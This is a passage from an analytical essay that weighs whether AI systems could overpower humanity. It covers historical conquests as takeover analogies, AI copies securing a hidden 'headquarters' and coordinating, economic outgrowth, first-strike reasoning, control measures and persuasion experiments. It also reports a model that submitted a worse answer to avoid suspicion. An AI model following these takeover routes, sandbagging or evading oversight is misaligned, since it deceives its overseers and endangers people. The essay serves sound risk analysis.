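Governments could also refuse to allow any of this. Binder thinks a refusal would be hard to sustain, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This seems right in the long run, but a country can't build an automated economy without chips, and few countries can make the advanced ones. If those few agreed to delay automation, they could do so for years.

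Binder replies to Lee that growth can continue for a long time before the last few tasks are automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This assumes that people can move to the jobs that need them. A former accountant can't learn to repair a lithography machine in a week, and may not want to live beside a mine in Chile. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue more generally that weak links hold back growth, because tasks that improve slowly limit what the others can achieve. Trammell and Korinek, also economists, find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth. Both can be true, since an economy could spend decades getting from 95% automation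 to 100%.

Even if Binder is right, his reply holds only while people are alive and willing to do the remaining tasks. An economy that needed people for one task in 20 could grow enormously, but it would fail Cotra's test, and those workers could still threaten to stop.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology might avoid most of these supply chains. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, and some bacteria can double in number within hours. Davidson and Hadshar also point to fruit flies, which have brains and can double in days, and to rats, which take about six weeks. Cotra imagines bacteria-like machines that run AI and copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thinks highly intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop something like this before ordinary robots are good enough to run the economy. Nate Soares's point about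 ribosomes supports her view, since ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things.

Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it may need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Living things also do much less than an industrial economy has to do. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* points out that the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy over long distances. Any machine that does these things needs batteries and cables, however small its parts are.

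Binder also estimates what more conventional technology could achieve. He describes thin plastic solar panels designed to last only a year, and calculates that a power system made from them, including the factories that build it, could double in ten days to a month. He thinks nanotechnology that stored energy and sent it long distances would also take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. These limits apply only to energy production, and robots and chips might take much longer to double.

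Today's technology is far from any of this. The AI-designed viruses that worked in the laboratory could copy themselves only inside living bacteria. A bacterium's doubling time is evidence that matter can copy itself quickly, but Cotra's machines would have to do the work of a chip as well as copy themselves.

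## How large a technological lead would it take to overpower humanity?

An AI could control excellent factories and still lose a conflict with the people around it. The size of the technological lead it would need to take over humanity's position depends partly on what counts as winning.

### Control and catastrophe

The usual standard is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An AI that wrecked civilisation and its own power supply would not meet this standard, because it would control nothing afterwards.

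Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defined a weaker "major strategic advantage" as enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI could gain this advantage by being very good at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the strength of people's defences.

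A few people already have a major strategic advantage. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, even with only ordinary human intelligence. None of these people could take over the world, which would require a decisive advantage, so the gap between the two kinds of advantage is wide. A major advantage would be reason enough to fear an AI, but only a decisive one would put it in the position humans now occupy.

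### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks history shows that a modest lead can be decisive. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he describes three conquests by small European forces:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost the capital, Tenochtitlan, in an uprising, and attacked it again in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
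- Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him, then through puppets. The Spanish needed until 1572 to complete their control.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped to plan Portugal's seizure of the main ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506 and had largely carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

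Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain conquests like Cortés's. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. He concludes that an AI with somewhat better technology and somewhat more cunning than its opponents might take over from a very small base. It might not even need new machines, because humans with AI advisers could defeat other humans and the advisers could end up in charge.

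### Disease, allies and steel

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, objected that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox and other European diseases killed much of the population, and the Inca civil war began after smallpox had killed the emperor and his heir. Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

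Kokotajlo replied that if a small force could beat a region 10,000 times its size after disease had cut that region's strength by 90%, the force still beat an opponent effectively 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this was far too mechanical, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and its harvests, so its ability to fight may fall by much more than 90%.

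I think Barnett is right about that, but Kokotajlo has a better reply about timing. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and found his most important allies, and disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo had added a caveat about "times of chaos" in response to the criticism, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

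The Spaniards' Indigenous allies are a more serious difficulty. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. In these books, Indigenous groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to pursue their own political goals. One of the historians, Stefan Rinke, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

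Other historians put technology first. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) argues that the Mexicans quickly recognised the technology gap, which included ships, navigation tools, printing presses and horses as well as steel and guns. Her account explains why the war was fought in Mexico rather than Spain, which the alliances don't explain. Ships also let the Spanish keep sending people, so they could outlast allies who had begun with far larger armies. Even Restall, according to the news outlet ICT, names Spanish steel as one of three causes of the Aztec defeat, along with disease and political rivalries.

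The Spaniards' technological lead was probably necessary to their victory, but it worked by making others want to join them. It would not have let 500 men defeat a healthy, united empire.

### When better weapons weren't enough

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that military innovations did little to cause European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. Europeans relied on local allies and usually deferred to the powerful states they met. They did dominate the seas, but Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that this was largely because the great land empires had little interest in fighting there.

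The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* gives examples of European failures. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained very little. In 1698 the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe the artillery fortress as the one European military asset that proved useful everywhere, so the loss of Mombasa suggests that even Europe's best military advantage had limits.

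Most of Sharman's examples involve a small technological lead or none, since Asian armies already had guns. They show that a small lead fails without allies, but not that a large one would. More recent wars are better evidence about large leads. American forces had far better weapons than their opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but the United States withdrew from both countries and its opponents took power. It could have destroyed either country, but it could not control either with the casualties and spending its voters would accept.

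Technological leads can also shrink during a war. Dyck mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. According to Kokotajlo, an Inca rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though it failed to retake the capital.

### Few machines and many helpers

Cortés's success suggests that an AI that controls few machines but has many human helpers should look for an existing conflict and strengthen one side, perhaps by offering it better plans, software or weapon designs. The helpers would not have to want an AI to rule them. The Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés without wanting Spanish rule, but the Spanish later broke treaties with their allies and took control.

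However, Cortés's men could still fight when allies deserted them, whereas the helpers of an AI with hardly any robots could defeat it by quitting. The AI would also need helpers with the right skills, such as repairing a data centre's cooling system.

Pizarro gained control of the Inca Empire by capturing one man whom millions obeyed. An AI might try something similar by blackmailing or impersonating a leader. But modern governments have lines of succession and separate chains of command, and taking over one of the world's almost 200 governments would leave the others free to respond.

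Disease is a poor precedent for an AI that is not yet self-sufficient, since smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

Afonso's campaign may be the closest parallel, because he seized the ports that trade passed through and left the inland empires alone. An AI that controlled a few essential computer networks or payment systems could likewise have great influence without governing anyone. But people would have strong reasons to win them back, whereas Sharman thinks the land empires had no strong reason to fight for control of the sea.

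### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could overthrow humanity without being cleverer than people. He thinks systems with roughly human abilities could win if they all worked together, by outnumbering people and controlling more resources.

Like Bensinger, Karnofsky relies on the gap between the computing needed to train a model and to run it. Suppose that training takes C calculations in total, that one copy needs r calculations a second, and that the copies run for T seconds. The computing that trained the model could then run

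N = C / (r × T)

copies. Karnofsky used rounded figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, with C = 10³⁰ and r = 10¹⁴. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so N is about 317 million copies for a year. He notes that this is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

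These were assumptions about a system that might exist around 2036, and training runs so far have used much less than 10³⁰ calculations. With C = 10²⁶ and the same running cost, the formula gives only about 32,000 copies. If each copy needed a hundredth as much computing, there would be 3.2 million. More recent writers are less specific. Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought note on the industrial explosion, wrote in 2025 that people would be able to run "millions of copies" of a powerful AI as soon as they had trained it. That number would be comparable to the size of the US armed forces and much smaller than the population of a continent.

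The number of copies matters less than what they could do. A million programmers without bodies could not fight as a million soldiers could, and people could switch off the computers they ran on. Karnofsky responds that the AI systems would first need a "headquarters", meaning property and servers safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent it for them, or secretly take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people, until attacking them seemed too dangerous.

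Each of these things is possible, but the argument then depends on secrecy and human help as well as the number of copies. Karnofsky also assumes at the start that the 317 million copies want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, rather than just do their jobs.

### Outgrowing the world

A lead could also become decisive without fighting, if one actor's economy grew so fast that everyone else's became insignificant. Suppose that an actor starts with a share s of world output and grows at a continuous rate a, while everyone else grows at a rate b. It overtakes all the others combined after

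t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (a − b)

years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts the world economy's growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which makes b equal to ln 1.03, or about 0.03. If the actor's output doubles every year, a is ln 2, or about 0.69. These are the results in years for several starting shares and doubling times:

| Starting share of world output | Doubles every year | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 5 years |
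|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 63 |
| 2% | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 10 |

An actor's starting share of world output matters much less than its growth rate. An actor with 0.1% is 20 times smaller than one with 2%, but if both double every year, it needs only about four and a half years longer to overtake the rest of the world. Economists disagree widely about how fast AI could make output grow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. A RAND simulation of the years 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. An actor that started with 2% of output and grew 3.8 points faster than everyone else would need more than a century to overtake them.

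In the 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy twice as large as its rival also grows twice as fast. If it starts at 5% a year and the rival at 2.5%, it is three times as large as the rival after ten years and 21 times as large after 19. The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then, but it shows how a small lead could widen without anybody making a mistake.

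Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, and the estimate presumably assumes that economies grow mainly through better technology. The conclusion doesn't follow if the larger economy simply has more people or more copies of the same factories.

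### Copying and trading

The overtaking calculation assumes that everyone else keeps growing at 3% a year. If they copied enough of the leader's methods to double their output every two years, an actor that started with 2% of total output and doubled it every year would need 11 years to overtake them instead of six. If they copied everything and grew as fast as the leader, it would never overtake them.

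Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that rivals could copy the technology. They can take apart a robot they have bought, hire or bribe people who know how it works, or train their own models on answers from someone else's. Trade also spreads technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with the best AI would make the most money by selling the AI's advice to factories in countries such as Germany, which would then have the new robots too.

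Trade also lets the other countries grow as one large economy, so Davidson thinks a country would need over half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks an AI boom could plausibly raise the United States' share from about a quarter to about 70%. Britain offers a precedent, since its share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

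The same calculation is less favorable to a company. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would be ahead in nine months. If it doubled every year, which is nearer to his estimate for early robots, the company would need almost nine years, and its monopoly on the best AI would probably have ended long before that.

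The source of AI progress would also affect how many people share the lead. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect rapid progress through better software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also required better chips, power would spread to the countries that help make them, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it required robots to build chip factories, countries with strong industry, such as China, would gain more power.

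*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models when one economic bloc's lead over another grows and when it fades. The leader gets a head start of three months to two years. The blocs' incomes converge in about 20% of the simulations. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responds.

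Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from very wide ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. In about five out of eight draws, the leader's technological lead fed its own growth. This feedback was present in 96% of cases that reached a hundredfold gap. The results are more useful for showing when followers can still respond. Once the leader was five times as rich as the followers, strong restrictions on its chips and AI progress prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without this feedback, but in only 12% of cases with it.

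These models are also difficult to apply to AI systems because they describe countries, companies and blocs, all of which own what they produce. An AI that ran the most productive factories on Earth would not have 2% of world output if a company owned the factories and its managers could replace the AI. The AI would first have to take control of the output, or people would have to give it control.

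### Striking first

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or maybe months, but only if no one attacked it or imposed a strong blockade.

That condition is hard to meet, because in the six-year example the fast-growing actor still has only about 13% of world output after three years. The others could see its factories and power plants by satellite and work out what was going to happen. They would have about seven times its output and good reason to act before it was too late.

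They might still fail to act. Some would be making money from the leader or relying on its products, and each would prefer someone else to bear the cost of a blockade. The leader could also promise to share its gains. Sytsma finds that acting early works much better than acting late. But early on, it is hardest to persuade people that a company or country with a few percent of the world's output is a threat.

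Nuclear weapons make a technological lead much harder to use. A country with a small economy can threaten a far richer one with losses that no victory would justify. To remove this threat, the side with the lead would need to destroy the weapons before anyone could launch them, or stop nearly all of them in flight. If a defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, the chance that it stops them all is only 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

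Better technology might eventually neutralize a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines or disabling the systems that send launch orders. But a country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons, or threaten to, before that happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that increasing automation could undermine nuclear deterrence or produce systems that miscalculate, leading to unintended escalation. Nuclear weapons therefore increase the technological lead an actor would need to take control, but they also make it easier to cause a catastrophe without such a lead.

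Missiles would protect people less well against an AI than against a foreign country. Data centres are easy targets, but many are near the cities of the governments that own the missiles. If copies of a hostile AI were running in a dozen countries, a government that relied on missiles to destroy them would have to bomb every one of those countries, including its own.

### One side or several?

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems acting together. When people object that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will balance the others, he replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems all side with one another against humans. He doesn't explain why they would, beyond saying that they would have many ways to communicate.

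Copies of the same model would find it easier to coordinate than strangers do, because each can predict fairly well what the others will do. But the copies that pooled their results in the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues all had the same task. Two copies that each pursue a high score from their own grader have the same kind of goal but not a shared one, like two people trying to win the same race. One might report the other's plot if that raised its own score.

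Kokotajlo doubts that AI systems would need much unity to overpower humanity. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war against each other during their conquest. Humans as a whole are an even better example, because they have fought each other throughout their history and gorillas have gained nothing from it.

Unlike gorillas, which can't ally with one human army against another, people could make agreements with some AI systems, or use them to watch and fight others, as Indigenous groups used the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans' experience shows that the stronger ally may not keep its side of the bargain. Still, an AI that expected to lose to its rivals might have good reason to prefer a deal with people to a world run by another AI.

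Competition could also make AI systems act before they were ready. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Suppose one has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but is certain to fail if the other acts first. Waiting is better only if the other has less than an 80% chance of acting within the year, because at 80% the overall chance of success after waiting is also 10%. If both systems make this calculation and expect the other to act soon, each has a reason to attempt a takeover now, even though it will probably fail.

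Failed attempts could still kill many people, which is why Sotala thinks a major strategic advantage deserves separate attention. They would also give people a warning while most AI systems remained under control. Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have tolerated a government for years may suddenly start fighting once they see that enough others will join them.

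## Would people keep control of the tools that AI systems build?

Inventors often don't control what they invent, because the companies that employ them own the patents and decide what to make. AI systems could similarly design better tools than people can while people still own and direct those tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something like this.

### From capability to power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they think people have to stop either capability from leading to power or power from leading to a loss of control.

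According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power. These people therefore try to align AI so that even a powerful system wouldn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect alignment to be a reliable defence, but they think society can stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

Most of the methods for keeping control come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a computer system gets only the access it needs for its task. An AI that designs a pumping station, for example, might be able to submit drawings but not order parts or open valves. Automatic circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, and monitors alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly.

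Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give AI systems more responsibility only as the systems prove reliable. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before letting it run a factory. This answers the worry that an AI will take its instructions too literally. The argument is weaker for an AI that recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour, as the Claude Mythos model seems to have done when it handed in a worse answer to avoid suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but engineers might not solve the problem in time.

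The analysis excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. This leaves a large gap on the question of whether AI systems would dominate people. Weapons are tools too, and a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to give a system power before anybody fully trusts it.

### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that the fair comparison is between AI and humans who have the best available tools. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as AI agents, the agents may never have an overwhelming lead.

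Grace accepts that built-in abilities are more convenient. Someone who can multiply in their head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. But she thinks this matters mostly for small, quick tasks, because anyone making a large financial decision will take the trouble to find one.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. Someone who does this plays as well as the program, so by this comparison AI hasn't outclassed people who use AI. But the person isn't really controlling the game, and might not notice if the program lost on purpose. Having the best tools keeps people in control only if they understand enough to reject bad suggestions.

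Narayanan and Kapoor think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that outcomes in many other tasks are so unpredictable that trained people already do nearly as well as possible. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Forecasting

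One common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Skill cannot remove the second term, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call irreducible error. If an event is 80% likely, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.16, and someone who says 70% has one of 0.17. If people are already this close to perfect, AI can hardly improve on their forecasts.

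However, the size of the second term depends on what the forecaster knows. An election might look like a coin toss to someone who follows the national polls but be more predictable to a machine that has read every local newspaper. So the limit on people's accuracy may not apply to AI.

The forecasting site Metaculus has run matches between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

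| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Each team had ten members in summer 2026, and the difference between them was far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Four professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

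This is close to a test of the prediction as worded, since the humans were trained and worked as a team. The main difference is that Metaculus asks about topics such as car deliveries and company filings as well as geopolitics. The prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched the professionals without beating them. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a ceiling, and the latest scores don't show whether the bots have reached one or are about to pass the professionals.

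AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first AI victory in the Cup. The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than Wilson's match because it ranks individual entrants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking especially of teams of trained people.

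A third comparison also suggests a tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the comparison isn't fair by Grace's standard, because the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the superforecasters couldn't have used the AI tools of 2026.

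Forecasting may also be a poor guide to other abilities. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, argues that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting. It compares the prediction to saying that AI won't matter much because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. The comparison is unfair to forecasters, who differ in skill, but the post is right that a limit in forecasting needn't apply to technology. An engineer can test a design and improve it, and a mathematician can check a proof. AI systems have already proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a tie with people in forecasting is weak evidence about whether AI could build much better tools.

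### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into anything might not need to break through safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

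The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. This coaching didn't reliably help. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write about as much as a debater and take as long, it only tied with the coached debaters.

This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but it also supports Grace's point about tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use AI to write their messages. A debater who could send AI-written replies might have matched the AI, though mostly by letting an AI write the arguments.

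A fourth experiment tested action as well as opinion. People received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more. After four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of AI on political opinions also faded over five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

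None of this tests the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people got 62.4% right with a human and 55.1% with Claude.

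So AI was better than motivated humans at getting people to do something that cost them money, but these people thought they were choosing the answer that would pay. Deceiving someone about a quiz question is much easier than persuading them to do something they know will hurt them. The human persuaders also had no special training. Claude's lead shrank by about one percentage point with each question, probably because people learned to distrust it.

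Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In the finance task, people were more likely to stake a bonus on an investment after talking to AI than after reading information cards. But the stake could double as well as halve, so investing wasn't clearly against their interests. There were also no human persuaders for comparison. The researchers point out that causing people real harm in an experiment would be unethical. That makes the prediction very hard to test fully, and it may remain untested for a long time.

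### When persuasion has to find an opening

In most of these experiments, people had agreed to talk about the subject on which the AI was meant to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed to this. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted into a conversation.

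Support for a $1,500 monthly payment shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader measure of opinion was small but detectable. In a different group, support shifted by 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the stealth group never saw it mentioned. Even people who did see the arguments barely changed their minds. The arguments were probably too brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. People in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

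This study doesn't test the prediction about self-interest either, because it measured opinions rather than actions. But it is good evidence for the distinction between capability and power. An instruction to persuade had little effect unless people had a long conversation about the subject. An AI trying to persuade a power-station engineer to bypass a safety rule might have the same trouble, unless its job already included answering the engineer's questions about safety.

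### Permission and trust

Affordances include the opportunity to talk to someone, a banking licence, access to customers and the right to sign contracts. An AI wouldn't get any of the last three just by designing a better bank.

Grace argues that people have a reason to withhold such things from AI systems they don't trust, because untrustworthy systems are less useful. An AI lawyer saves a client much less work if the client has to check every clause of a contract, so the client may prefer a less brilliant system whose work doesn't need checking. If AI systems had goals of their own and people knew it, businesses would have a selfish reason to give them less to do.

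Narayanan and Kapoor give some evidence that markets can reward caution. Among American self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that social media turned out differently. Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation system has harmed a teenager or a democracy than to see that a car has hit somebody.

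Faults in AI-designed tools could show up quickly or only after many years. If a robot keeps dropping windscreens, the factory will replace it. But if a new material slowly weakens over 20 years, its maker could outcompete more careful rivals long before anyone discovers the fault.

### Competition and checking

The competition that rewards trustworthy AI can also reward people for supervising it less. Suppose two companies each have staff who can review ten AI-written changes a day. One reviews every change, so it can make only ten a day. The other reviews one change in a hundred, so it can make 1,000. The second company will have more unnoticed faults, but if the AI is fairly reliable, it may still win most of the customers.

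Narayanan and Kapoor say that if a person has to approve every action, the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They therefore prefer audits and automatic monitoring, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. But the same pressure applies to monitoring. If AI also does most of the monitoring, as it already does at Anthropic, people have control only if the monitors are reliable.

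People may also be unable to check the tools they own. The owner of an AI-designed chemical plant has the legal right to shut it down, but that right is of little use if the owner can't tell when to use it. Asking the AI for an explanation may not help much. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how strongly people suspected their AI partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (r = 0.05). The AI persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and a long explanation full of facts could reassure an owner in the same way.

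Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can verify a formal proof that a program meets its specification, even if no one has read the program. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this for safety-critical code. Somebody still has to write the right specification, though, and there is no equivalent proof that a new drug is safe or that a factory will not harm the people living nearby.

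### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI disobeying them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce most of the wealth, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

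Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxes can more easily ignore its citizens, although Norway shows that it doesn't have to. Kulveit and colleagues think the effects would reinforce each other. Companies that ran mostly on AI could use their wealth to influence laws and culture, and the new laws could further reduce people's influence over the economy.

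Growth alone could make people economically marginal, even if nobody became poorer. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year and AI produces 10, and AI's output then doubles every year while human output stays the same. After ten years, AI produces 10,240 units and people produce less than 1% of the total, so a strike by human workers would hardly be noticeable.

People might keep control by owning the AI systems and voting for the government. An owner doesn't have to be productive to have power, and shareholders already live off companies whose work they couldn't do. But ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. If those also relied mainly on AI, people would have to trust the AI to keep upholding claims that they could no longer enforce themselves. Many people also own very little, so they could lose their bargaining power as workers without gaining any as owners.

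Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible process that nobody has observed from beginning to end. People would have years to notice it, and could tax AI companies, spread ownership or reserve some decisions for humans. But each of these measures would put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't do the same, so competition could make the process hard to stop even if most people disliked it.

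### Dominance by a few people

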